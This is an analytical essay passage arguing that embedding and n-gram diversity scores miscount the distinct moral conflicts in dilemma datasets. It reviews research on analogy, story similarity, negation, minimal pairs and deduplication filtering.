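The textbook chapter *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy* summarises this work and a 1983 follow-up. About 10% of participants solved the tumour problem unaided, and 30% did so after reading the story. With a hint to use the story, 75–92% succeeded. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that the hint helped significantly.

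So most participants could match the general's army to the doctor's rays, but few thought to do it. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people spontaneously transfer solutions much less often when the two problems come from different domains and look dissimilar. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes findings that people tend to remember earlier cases by their surface features, though she notes that other researchers later disputed this.

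These experiments tested problem-solving, which is harder than comparing two texts side by side, but they still give a reason to doubt that a quick reading is enough to check a dilemma set. Someone who skims 500 dilemmas about hospitals, ships and orchestras may not notice that the same choice recurs. A reader can at least be given a hint about what to look for, but the standard embedding scores have no equivalent.

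### What embeddings track in stories

Researchers have tested embeddings on pairs of short stories that people rated for shared structure. *STORYANALOGY* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) contains 24,388 pairs of stories, each about 20 tokens long, which a language model wrote as likely analogies. Crowd workers rated each pair from 0 to 3 for the similarity of its entities and topics, and again for the similarity of its relations. One pair, in which Tom has the wrong key to an entrance and Jane has the wrong password to a website, scored 1.0 for entities and 2.7 for relations.

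The researchers then correlated each rating with the cosine similarities from several encoders. The table gives the average correlation over four sources of stories and, separately, the correlation for everyday social stories, which are the closest to moral dilemmas. The last row compares the crowd workers with experts.

| Similarity from | Entities, all stories | Relations, all stories | Entities, everyday stories | Relations, everyday stories |
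|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ada | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| SimCSE | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Crowd workers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

On average, the encoders tracked entities better than relations, as one would expect if the setting dominates. But the gap is modest, and it disappears in the everyday stories, where the encoders tracked both poorly. The weak correlation with relations is a more serious problem than the gap when counting conflicts, because the count depends on relations.

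Cheng and colleagues also tested older word vectors using only the nouns or only the verbs of each story. The noun vectors correlated about twice as strongly with entity similarity (0.26) as with relation similarity (0.13). The verb vectors correlated more strongly with relation similarity (0.22) than with entity similarity (0.18). This fits the pattern in set A, where a new setting replaces nearly all the nouns.

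The "analogy score" combines the two ratings and is high when the relations match and the entities don't. OpenAI-ada's correlation with it was 0.01, against 0.63 for people. The near-zero figure looks worse than it is because entity similarity lowers the analogy score, so any measure that rises with both kinds of similarity will tend to have a correlation near zero.

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test because the two kinds of similarity can favor different answers. It uses short stories that crowd workers had written to illustrate proverbs such as "no pain, no gain". For each story, the task is to decide which of two others has the same message. Sometimes the right answer also has similar characters, places or actions, and sometimes only the wrong one does.

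A sentence encoder picked the right answer 84.3% of the time when surface features favoured it, but 1.0% of the time when they favoured the wrong answer. In the second case, guessing would give 50%, and two human testers averaged 91.4%.

The design partly explains that 1%. To get a story with the same message but a different surface, the researchers took the same-message story that a sentence encoder placed furthest away, so the encoder was almost bound to fail. Still, nearly every story tested was further from some story with the same message than from one with a different message and a similar surface. A set of stories that all illustrate one proverb can therefore have high dispersion.

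McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, returned to the same stories and scored 446 pairs on eight simple measures, including several forms of word and n-gram overlap and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. On each measure, pairs with the same proverb had much the same distribution of scores as pairs with different proverbs. This is the most direct evidence that neither of the standard ways of measuring variety can be used to determine whether two stories have the same point.

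*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a competition built on 1,039 triples of plot summaries from Wikipedia, is the largest recent test with human judgements. Annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, considering the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme but not the setting. In an example from their instructions, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. Her story counts as more similar to one in which Karen finds Alex's lost ring than to one in which Brian finds his own backpack.

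MiniLM, the small encoder described earlier, agreed with the annotators on 58.5% of the test triples. Counting shared words matched them on 56.25%. With 400 triples in each test, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the two methods are indistinguishable. A stronger encoder, e5, reached 66.75%. The best entry in the embedding track reached 72%, after its developers reduced each story to a description of its course of action.

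These figures describe hard cases. The organisers kept only triples on which two language models disagreed, and they chose candidates in a way that partly removed the influence of ordinary sentence similarity. MiniLM would probably do better on a random sample of stories. But a set that deliberately repeats a trade-off in new settings also consists largely of hard cases, because it changes the topic while keeping the structure the same.

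### When a model can compare both stories

In 2023, language models that could read both stories had much the same weakness as embeddings. Cheng and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions in which one wrong answer shared many nouns with the original story. One question began with acid in rainwater breaking down rock in which plants grow. The right answer was about salt water eroding metal on which corals thrive, and the wrong answer with matching nouns was about roots breaking up rock. GPT-3.5 chose the right story 37.1% of the time and the one with matching nouns 55.8% of the time. People were right 85.7% of the time. GPT-4 answered only 29.1% of the hardest questions by Sourati and colleagues correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

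Those scores are now out of date. McGovern and colleagues asked newer models to rate how well each of 20 stories paralleled a given one. They scored the resulting rankings by *mean average precision*, which is 1 when every story with the same proverb ranks above every story with a different one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in versions from late 2025, both scored 0.82. GPT-5.2 rated a randomly chosen matching story above a randomly chosen non-matching one 89% of the time. The lists mixed easy and hard comparisons, so this figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 29.1%, but the improvement is clearly large.

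Small models did not do as well. With the same prompt, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.35 and put the matching story first in only 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance. To test whether such a model might represent the parallel internally without using it in its answers, the researchers used *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. On a different task, finding parallel phrases in Latin sermons, a probe scored 0.93 and the prompted model only 0.18. But on the stories the probe scored 0.35, no better than the prompt, and plain cosine similarity scored 0.32. The small model therefore doesn't seem to have much hidden knowledge of this kind of parallel that a better prompt could bring out.

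The SemEval results support this. The best language-model system agreed with the annotators 78% of the time, which is about the accuracy the organisers estimate for a single annotator. They put the ceiling at 89% because some labels are probably wrong. In a pilot without the filter for difficult triples, language models did very well with no examples.

The gap between embeddings and prompted models probably arises partly because a prompted model is given both stories and can match their parts. It can pair the nurse with the deckhand and the medication charts with the safety checks, as Gentner's theory requires. An encoder must produce its vector for the nurse's story without access to the story it will be compared with. The competition's *Task Details* page requires entrants to create each embedding from a single story.

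The 2026 results show that strong language models can often recognise that two stories have the same structure, even though the distance between the stories' embeddings barely reflects it. So one can no longer argue, as one could in 2023, that shared structure is beyond automatic methods and that embedding scores are the best available.

### A shared plot and a shared trade-off

All of this evidence comes from stories, and most of them contain no moral conflict. In one, Dan finds a purse and returns it, and nobody has to give anything up. The results support the explanation for overcounting, but we can't use them to estimate how much overcounting to expect in a set of dilemmas.

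Two dilemmas can also share a plot without sharing a trade-off, as the texts of set B do. Conversely, the trade-off in set A, between loyalty and the safety of others, can arise in a plot without faked records. A doctor faces it when deciding whether to tell the licensing authority that an old friend is no longer fit to drive. A measure that followed plots perfectly would treat this as a new conflict.

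A proverb is closer to a trade-off than a plot is, because it leaves out the events. But a proverb states the lesson of a story, and a dilemma stops before anyone has learned one. Most dilemmas also stop before the outcomes, which the SemEval annotators considered.

The human judgements are also less clear-cut than the percentages suggest. The SemEval annotators had fairly low agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They cited the abstract theme in 98.6% of their decisions but agreed very little on when each aspect had mattered. Embedding systems that matched the annotators more often were also better at grouping stories by genre, so they may have succeeded partly by detecting genre rather than structure. People comparing dilemmas would need a more specific question, such as which values each option sacrifices.

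### Can a new setting change the conflict?

A good objection to calling set A one conflict is that the three people have different reasons to report. A nurse has a professional duty to protect her patients, and many people would say that this leaves her little choice. A deckhand who stays silent may drown along with everyone else, so reporting the shipmate is partly self-defence. The violinist has no professional responsibility for fire safety. If these differences matter, occupation is part of the conflict, and an embedding that separates the three cases reflects a real difference between them.

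The objection is right about the occupations, since a job that brings a duty is a decisive detail, not part of the setting. How much this affects a count depends on how finely one describes the conflict. Gick and Holyoak faced the same question when comparing the fortress and tumour problems. The mines threaten the general's own army, while the rays threaten the patient's healthy tissue, so the two problems don't match at that level of detail. In a slightly more abstract description, a direct attack is impossible in both, and the mismatch disappears.

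The scores still misreport variety, because the distance between two texts doesn't depend on whether a duty has changed. Moving the nurse's story to a pharmacy or a fire station would replace many of its words but keep a professional duty to protect the public. Adding that the deckhand is the ship's safety officer would take only a few words but create a new duty.

Even if we accept the objection in full and count three conflicts in set A, it has only as many as set B. The scores should then be equal, but the mean distance calculated earlier was eight times as large for set A.

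## Why do morally decisive details barely move the scores?

The three texts of set B are identical except for their last five words, which state the reason against the rescue. Those words affect both kinds of score roughly in proportion to their share of the text, which is very small.

### One changed word

Changing "refused" to "granted" in B1 makes it end "Its owner has granted permission." Ana can now take the boat with a clear conscience, so the conflict is gone. Replacing one word changes at most n of a text's n-grams, in this case 2 of the 17 bigrams. Two identical copies of B1 have a distinct-2 of 0.50, while B1 and the altered version have a distinct-2 of 0.56. If B1 were paired with a retelling that kept the conflict but used entirely different words, the two texts would score 1.00. The retelling therefore raises the score more than eight times as much as the edit that removes the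 conflict.

Longer texts make this worse. In a dilemma of 200 words, one changed word affects 2 of 199 bigrams.

Pooling, which averages the token vectors into one, dilutes a detail in the same way. Suppose two texts differ only in their endings, which make up a share p of the tokens. As in the earlier model of set A, let the average vectors of the endings and of the shared text all have length 1 and be at right angles. The cosine similarity of the two texts is then

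$$\cos = \frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-p)^2 + p^2}$$

In set B, the endings make up 5 of the 18 words in each text, which gives a cosine of 0.87 and a Vendi Score of 1.42 for the three texts. If Ana's story opened with 95 shared words and kept the same five-word endings, the cosine would rise to 0.997 and the Vendi Score would fall to 1.01. The set would still have three conflicts, but the score would barely reflect them because of added details such as the weather and the harbour.

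This model, like the model of set A, ignores context. In a well-trained encoder, "refused" could also change the vectors for "boat" and "Ana", so a single word could have a large effect.

### Small changes that philosophers have argued over

Moral philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one respect to see whether it matters. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels describes two men, Smith and Jones, who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in intending to drown his cousin too, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones stands by while he drowns.

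Rachels concludes that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that killing is therefore not in itself worse than letting die. He was arguing against an American Medical Association policy that allowed doctors to stop treatment in some cases but forbade mercy killing. Neither story is a moral conflict as defined here, since greed is the only reason for wanting the boy dead. On Rachels's view, whether the man kills the boy or lets him die does not change the values at stake, their weight, or how we should judge the man. If Rachels is right, it is not an error for an embedding to place the two stories close together.

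Shelly Kagan objects to this style of argument in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Drawing a general conclusion from one pair assumes that moral factors add up, so that a factor that makes no difference in one pair makes none anywhere. But factors may interact. If two factors multiply and one is zero, changing the other makes no difference in that case but could make a large one elsewhere. Smith and Jones may have such bad motives that nothing else matters much, but killing and letting die could still differ morally when the agent means well.

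The trolley cases are a good test. In Philippa Foot's original version (*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, 1967), the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one. He will kill somebody either way, so two duties not to kill conflict, and he should kill as few people as possible.

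Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), put a bystander at a switch instead. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five men die but kills nobody. His conflict is between a duty not to kill and a duty to help, so replacing "driver" with "bystander" changes one of the opposed duties. Thomson thought that he may still turn the trolley, so Foot's explanation must be incomplete.

Thomson thought the bystander may not push a man off the footbridge into the trolley's path. In her account, pushing the man infringes his rights, whereas turning the trolley redirects an existing threat by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. If so, the footbridge case adds a value to one side of the conflict. You could also say that both cases involve the same duty not to kill, but that it weighs more on the footbridge. A strict utilitarian would say nothing relevant has changed.

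In Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, from *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), 78 people in a Manhattan park judged whether the chairman of a company had acted intentionally. Each person read one of two versions of a story. In the first, the chairman approves a new programme to increase profits after learning that it will also harm the environment, and says that he doesn't care about the harm. In the second, the programme will also help the environment, and he is just as indifferent. Of those who read the first version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally.

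The result is about whether people consider a side effect intentional, but swapping "harm" for "help" also removes the conflict. Profit and the environment favour different options in the "harm" version and the same option in the "help" version. A researcher who counts conflicts should record the lost conflict and leave out the change in attributed intention.

If Kagan is right that a factor can be irrelevant in one story and decisive in another, no fixed list of important words will work for every story. An average of fixed word vectors is additive in the way he criticises, because "promised" contributes the same vector whether or not someone has released Ana from her promise. Modern encoders could avoid this, but it takes experiments to find out how far they do.

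### Negations and single-word edits

People notice small edits. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded 30 short moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping the wording similar, sometimes changing only a single letter. One scenario described a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and people gave it an average morality rating of 2.56. When the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, the rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two versions 3.70 and 3.81.

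Encoders have a similar weakness with negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated the paraphrase as almost equivalent to the original, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine encoders, the original's cosine similarity was between 0.82 and 0.95 with the paraphrase, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with the negation. Eight of the encoders scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

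Headlines chosen as examples can mislead, so Cao also negated the first sentence in each pair of a standard similarity dataset. In pairs that people had rated very similar (0.8 to 1), the first sentence was closer to its partner than to its negation 77% of the time. In pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, this fell to about half the time. An encoder therefore tends to give a sentence and its negation about the same similarity score as two roughly equivalent sentences.

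This is hardly an error by the dataset's own standard. Its scale assigns 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent although some *important* information differs or is missing, and 0.2 to texts that merely share a topic. On this scale, B1 and the version in which the owner has agreed deserve a fairly high score. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes the many search systems that only have to find texts with relevant content from some applications that must determine whether two texts express the same proposition. These applications have to separate texts with swapped roles, reattached adjectives or an added "not". Counting conflicts also requires such distinctions, but researchers do it with encoders built largely to find relevant content.

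A negation affects the score even less in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about research grants that says funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave the two versions a cosine of 0.96. Surprisingly, negating one of them raised it to 0.98, though this is a single example from one encoder.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, collected 56 edits that break the meaning of an instruction and scored them with an encoder from a deployed system. Their cosine similarities to the original were all between 0.832 and 0.9997. One edit, which changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, scored 0.96. The 15 faithful rewrites in the same test scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no cut-off could separate the two groups.

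Some edits were harder to detect than negation. Frias reports how often the cosine placed an altered instruction further from the original than a faithful rewrite, where guessing would give 50%. On the test texts from a separate writing session, the rate was 44% for negations, 12.5% when "must" became "should", and 7% when a quantity or unit changed. These results are worrying for moral dilemmas because the strength of a duty and the number of people at risk are two of the most common decisive details.

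However, Frias also shows that such comparisons understate how well encoders detect reversals. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by replacing most of its words. In his texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a full paraphrase about 6%, so comparing the two partly tests word overlap. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders placed the reversal further from the original 79–90% of the time. The deployed encoder still performed close to chance. These tests are small, with ten pairs for each combination of conditions and one annotator, but they rule out the popular claim that embeddings can't represent a reversal.

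A variety score depends on the size of the differences between texts. In the matched comparisons, the average cosine gap between same-meaning and opposite-meaning texts was at most 0.087. Changing the story moves the cosine far more. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a mean similarity of 0.90 between moral dilemmas and neutrally reworded versions of them, compared with 0.27 for a random baseline. The encoders differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, an encoder can order nearly every reversal and paraphrase correctly while the reversals add almost nothing to the mean distance, which consists mostly of differences between stories.

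The 0.90 similarity was used to check that rewording the dilemmas had preserved their meaning. It shows that the new versions are about the same events, but it can't show that every decisive detail survived, because an instruction to withhold a drug and an instruction to give it can have a similarity above 0.90.

### Which edits encoders miss

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on five kinds of edit. It converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one part of the graph, and turned the result back into a sentence. Each encoder then had to place the original closer to a paraphrase than to the altered sentence. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and found that at least 98% differed in meaning from the original.

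The table gives the share of cases in which the altered sentence was at least as close as the paraphrase. The percentages come from the researchers' sentences, and the examples apply each edit to set B.

| Edit | Example | At least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "Its owner has *granted* permission." | 31% |
| Negation | "Its owner has *not* refused permission." | 29% |
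| Swapped roles | "*Her captain* promised *her* otherwise." | 21% |
| Missing detail | "She promised otherwise." | 10% |
| Broader word | "Her own *relative* would drown." | 9% |

The encoders were right in most cases, and the best of them did much better than the average. Their worst errors were on edits that would remove a conflict. Two features of the test limit what we can infer. First, the researchers kept only altered sentences that another model confidently classified as contradicting the original. The endings of B1 and B2 don't contradict each other, so the main test doesn't cover set B. Second, an encoder passes if it places the altered sentence even slightly further from the original than it places the paraphrase, and a slight difference hardly affects a variety score.

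Many duties depend on who holds which role, so swapping the roles can change who has the duty. In "Ana promised the captain", Ana has a duty, but in "the captain promised Ana", the captain does. A score based only on word counts can't separate the two because they contain exactly the same words.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive version that kept the meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swapped the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four language models tested, the internal vector of the original was closer to that of the swapped version than to that of the passive. People rated the passive as more similar to the original.

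The models were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which are old and were never trained to produce sentence embeddings, so the 21% in the table is a better guide to current practice. Some of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did distinguish who acted on whom, but this information had little influence on the overall vector.

Details of the setting can affect the scores more than they should. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) compared German and French sentences that differed in one word. In both languages and for every encoder, replacing a proper name lowered the similarity more than replacing any other part of speech. If this also holds for English dilemmas, changing Ana's name would move the embedding further than changing "refused" to "granted".

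Training an encoder to give more weight to facts only partly solves the problem. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained an encoder to rank a faithful restatement in a different style above a nearly identical text with a factual error. Training shifted 98.5% of the comparisons in the intended direction, but the encoder still ranked the right text higher in only 29% of them.

### Minimal pairs about morality

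Most of this evidence comes from ordinary sentences, but *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) introduces a set of moral prompts. The set began with 73 *minimal pairs*, prompts that differ as little as possible but call for opposite moral judgements. The pairs cover 16 ethical domains, and the prompts in each pair differ by 4.2 tokens on average. In one pair, a model has to complete "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The first prompt sets honesty against people's lives, while the second gives little reason to lie, so the edit nearly removes the conflict.

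The researchers later wrote shorter edits of one to three tokens and asked five people to rate the pairs without telling them each pair's intended category. They kept 80 moral pairs, including one in which someone either comforts or mocks a crying child at a playground. These pairs are very good evidence that one word can reverse a moral judgement, but most people would see no dilemma in mocking a child. The pairs test whether a measure detects a moral difference, which is easier than telling one conflict from another.

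The study tests the internal parts of 14 language models and does not measure the distance between embeddings. For each pair, the researchers copied one attention head's output from the better version into the worse version and recorded how far the model's answer moved. The heads that moved moral answers also moved judgements about manners, prudence and evidence, so they seem to serve evaluation in general.

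One of their side results does resemble the problem with embeddings. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned features. These approximations described each prompt fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions in a pair. On a measure where 1 means the approximation explains the whole difference, the median was 0.04. So an accurate summary of two texts can leave out what separates them, because the difference is a small part of each.

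### One wallet, several conflicts

Set B is artificial, but a large published set has a similar structure. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 3,302 five-step dilemmas. In their example, you find a wallet when you desperately need money, so honesty conflicts with your own need. A stranger then claims the wallet but seems unfamiliar with it. Finally, the stranger pulls a knife and demands it.

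The wallet is the same throughout, but the reasons for handing it over change. The stranger's ignorance weakens the case for doing so, because you may be giving it to a thief. The knife adds your own safety as a reason to hand it over. If the stranger isn't the owner, honesty, which was at first a reason to give up the wallet, is now a reason to keep it for someone else. Wu and colleagues designed the second to fourth steps to add new value conflicts without changing the surface context.

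Treating the steps as repetitions would hide shifts in the models' preferences. The researchers scored how often each of nine models chose a value when it was an option, from −0.5 for strong avoidance to +0.5 for strong preference. Between the first and last steps, Gemini's score for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182, and GLM-4-Air's score for loyalty fell from −0.232 to −0.314. Care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24 for every model. We can't attribute the shifts to the new values alone, because the stakes also rose at each step and the models saw their own earlier choices.

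Wu and colleagues don't report embedding distances, but differences between steps of the same story would barely affect a mean pairwise distance, just as duplicates barely affect it. The set's 16,510 steps form about 136 million pairs, and only 33,020 of those (0.024%) come from the same story.

Nearest-neighbour similarity is sensitive to such close pairs, but it would treat the new conflicts as repetition. If each step has a neighbour with a similarity of 0.95, the steps will look nearly as repetitive as exact copies.

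### Are near-identical texts redundant?

One defence of the scores, that three texts about Ana's boat contain less information than three unrelated stories, is partly right. If a model misunderstands the flood, or has seen many stories in which heroes take boats, this will affect its answers to all three texts. Researchers who remove near-duplicates from a dataset have good reason to worry about such shared errors.

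Statistics gives a way to calculate the loss. Suppose a set of N texts consists of groups of m near-identical ones, and a model's answers within a group have a correlation of ρ. For estimating the model's average answer, the set is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. With 300 texts in groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, that is 150.

But researchers often want to know how much a detail changes the answer, and then the correlation helps. If each answer has a variance of σ², the difference between the answers to two versions has a variance of

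$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

When a model's answers to two versions of a story have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has half the variance it would have for two unrelated stories. With a correlation of 0.8, it has a fifth. Whatever the model gets wrong about the flood affects both versions and largely cancels out. If a model would take the boat against the owner's wishes but not against a promise, we can also be fairly confident that the promise explains the difference. If the promise had come from a story about a hospital, the hospital could explain it just as well.

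*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses an existing set of claims about justice, arranged in groups of four minimally edited versions of the same claim, some reasonable and some not. The researchers used the prompt to induce an emotion and measured whether the gap between the model's ratings of reasonable and unreasonable versions shrank. With negative emotions, it shrank in 30–58% of the groups, depending on the model. Comparing ratings within a group keeps the subject almost constant, which comparing unrelated claims would not.

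A set of conflicts that all involve boats and floods would still be a poor one, because a model might keep promises to captains but break them to patients, and the set would miss this. Evaluators need varied settings to check whether a preference generalises, as well as near-identical texts to find out what it depends on.

The defence is most convincing for texts that differ only in trivial ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to change one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day, while altering no more than about 10% of the tokens. Such versions are useful for testing a model's consistency, but they add no conflicts, so a score that treats them as near-duplicates is correct. Changing "refused" to "granted" in B1 alters 1 word in 18, well within the same limit, but it removes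 the conflict. We therefore can't tell from the size of an edit whether it changed a trivial detail or a morally decisive one.

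## What happens when dilemma sets are judged or filtered by these scores?

Researchers use these scores to describe finished sets and to decide which dilemmas to keep. A misleading description can be corrected later, but a bad filter removes conflicts from the set, as happens when sets A and B are filtered together.

### Removing duplicates from sets A and B

A common way to remove near-duplicates is to go through the texts in order and drop any text whose cosine similarity to one already kept exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the cosines are those assumed earlier, 0.2 within set A and 0.9 within set B, with a cosine of 0.1 between any text in set A and any text in set B.

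The filter keeps the nurse, the deckhand and the violinist, because 0.2 is far below the threshold. It also keeps B1 but drops B2 and B3, the drowning son and the promise to the captain, because they are too similar to B1. The four remaining texts contain only two conflicts. Keeping one text per conflict would also leave four texts (A1 and all of set B), but they would contain four conflicts.

| Selection | Texts | Conflicts | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
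|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six texts | 6 | 4 | 0.72 | 3.90 |
| Filter at 0.85 | 4 | 2 | 0.85 | 3.86 |
| One text per conflict | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.17 |

The selection with fewer conflicts scores better on both measures. The mean distance rises when the filter removes half of the conflicts, so a researcher who compared the set before and after filtering would conclude that the filter had worked.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. Above 0.9, all six texts stay, including the repeats in set A. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the result is the same as at 0.85. Between 0.1 and 0.2, one text from each set is left.

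### 300,000 distinct requests?

Zhang and colleagues generated over 410,000 user requests from pairs of values and had the same problem on a much larger scale. Part of the similarity was deliberate, because for each pair a language model wrote a neutral request and then two more versions in which the user leans strongly towards one of the values.

To find out how many requests were distinct, the researchers used *k-center selection* on embeddings from Google's Gemini encoder. The algorithm starts with a random request and repeatedly adds the one that is furthest from everything it has already selected. If T is the set of selected requests, the next one is

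$$\arg\max_i\; \min_{j \in T}\, \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$$

The algorithm stops when the furthest request is within a distance δ of a selected one. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.92 if the embeddings have length 1. This left about 300,000 requests. The same algorithm, applied to sets A and B with four texts to select, picks all of set A and one text from set B, whichever text it starts with.

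The paper's main text describes the 300,000 requests as a subset in which "even the most similar query pairs elicit different model response behaviors". The appendix makes the weaker claim that the requests could "potentially elicit" different responses, and its evidence is the distance cut-off and a few example pairs.

The example for a distance of 0.4 shows that two dilemmas can meet this cut-off and still pose the same trade-off, a career against time with one's children, in very similar settings. One user could become chief executive of a renewable-energy startup, and the other could co-found a startup with a former colleague. Both would work 70–80 hours a week, both have a child who wants them to coach soccer, and both remember their own father's absence.

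The pair at 0.6 arguably shares a trade-off as well. A manager has to tell a team that quarterly results are down 15%, and a founder wonders whether to tell staff that the company has three months of cash left. Both have to weigh openness against keeping people at work. The appendix also uses the same pair of questions about crime statistics as its example for both 0.5 and 0.3, so at least one is misplaced.

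The 300,000 requests also come from only 150,000 value pairs, so each pair has at least two requests on average. Different versions of a request are useful for testing how a chatbot responds to a user who has already taken a side. But they shouldn't count as separate conflicts if they set the same values against each other in the same situation.

The study has two safeguards that a purely embedding-based selection would lack. First, the researchers drew the value pairs at random before any request existed, so the requests would start from a wide range of conflicts even if the embeddings contained no information about values.

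This protection is imperfect because a request can fail to reflect the value pair it came from. In one request that came from "task adherence" and "business optimization", a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Most readers would probably see a conflict between following instructions and being honest, and many other value pairs could lead to the same conflict.

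The second safeguard measures how much models' responses to a request differ. Twelve models answered every request, and a language model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured each value. The standard deviation of these ratings across the twelve models was calculated for each value, and the larger of the two is the request's disagreement score. To choose requests for their main analyses, the researchers multiplied distances by this score and used a cut-off of 0.8.

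This weighting could keep more of set B. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so B2 could stay alongside B1 if its disagreement score were above about 1.8. That is plausible, since the study's threshold for high disagreement is 1.5. But the weighting wouldn't remove the repeats in set A. If models disagree about whether the nurse should report her friend, they may well disagree about the deckhand too, and both texts would stay.

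A disagreement score measures how models differ on one request, but the claim about the 300,000 is about how responses differ between two requests. The researchers could have tested this claim directly, at least for the three versions of each request, by counting how often a model's rating changed from one version to another. They had the data to do this because the ratings for all three versions use the same scale.

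None of this undermines the study's main finding. Zhang and colleagues were looking for problems in the documents that developers write to specify how their models should behave, and they found that requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed were more likely to expose such problems. A set can help expose them even if many of its requests repeat a conflict already in the set.

### Balancing values, topics and scenes

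*D2VBench*, a set of 10,000 dilemmas in Chinese, combines a list of values with deduplication. For each of its 158 value concepts, a language model wrote as many basic scenarios as possible. The researchers used MiniLM to remove near-duplicates, had a model expand the remaining scenarios into dilemmas, and removed near-duplicates again. They don't state a similarity threshold, so we can't tell how different two texts had to be for both to be kept. MiniLM was also trained mainly on English, so its similarity scores for Chinese text are hard to trust.

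The order of the steps also matters, because human annotators added reasons for acting against the value in question after deduplication. One dilemma was originally about a pesticide dealer who would like to sell something less toxic but whose customers find the alternatives slow and expensive. The annotators added a government ban, a father who sees the change as a betrayal of family tradition, and competitors who threaten a boycott. These details change the conflict by bringing in legal duty and family loyalty. Two similar pesticide stories could have become different conflicts at this step, but only if the filter had kept both.

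*D2VBench* includes a map of 2,500 dilemmas as evidence of variety. Nearby points on the map have similar scenes, and the labels include "school", "hospital", "journalist" and "border". The paper presents the map only as an intuitive view of how diverse the scenes are, which is fair. The texts of set A would also be far apart on such a map. The value list is better evidence, but it covers only one side of each conflict, as explained earlier.

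*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu et al., 2024) instead used a statistical topic model to sort over 50,000 generated dilemmas, then sampled equally from each topic. The topics describe the stories' backgrounds, such as family, school or the workplace, so the same trade-off can appear under several topics. In "business & organization", a volunteer wonders whether to reveal how much a charity spends on administration. In "self image & social", a reviewer with a large following wonders whether to criticise a company's potentially harmful product. Both have to choose between informing the public and protecting an organisation's reputation.

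Balancing the topics keeps both stories. It also left the values uneven. When the researchers sorted the values by moral foundations, a psychological classification with five categories, fairness made up 35% of them.

Chiu and colleagues also used embeddings to check whether their dilemmas resembled real ones. They retrieved the three closest dilemmas for each of 30 Reddit posts, and their two raters judged about half of them similar to the post. In one post, a father of two small children plays Dungeons & Dragons every other Sunday, and his wife wants him to stop. Both raters judged this post similar to a dilemma about a video gamer whose new partner feels neglected, but not to one about a musician whose music takes time away from their children.

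The musician's trade-off is arguably closer to the father's, since in both a hobby takes a parent away from young children, though the gamer's story is closer in setting. This is only one example, but it suggests that people asked whether two dilemmas are "similar" may not compare the conflicts.

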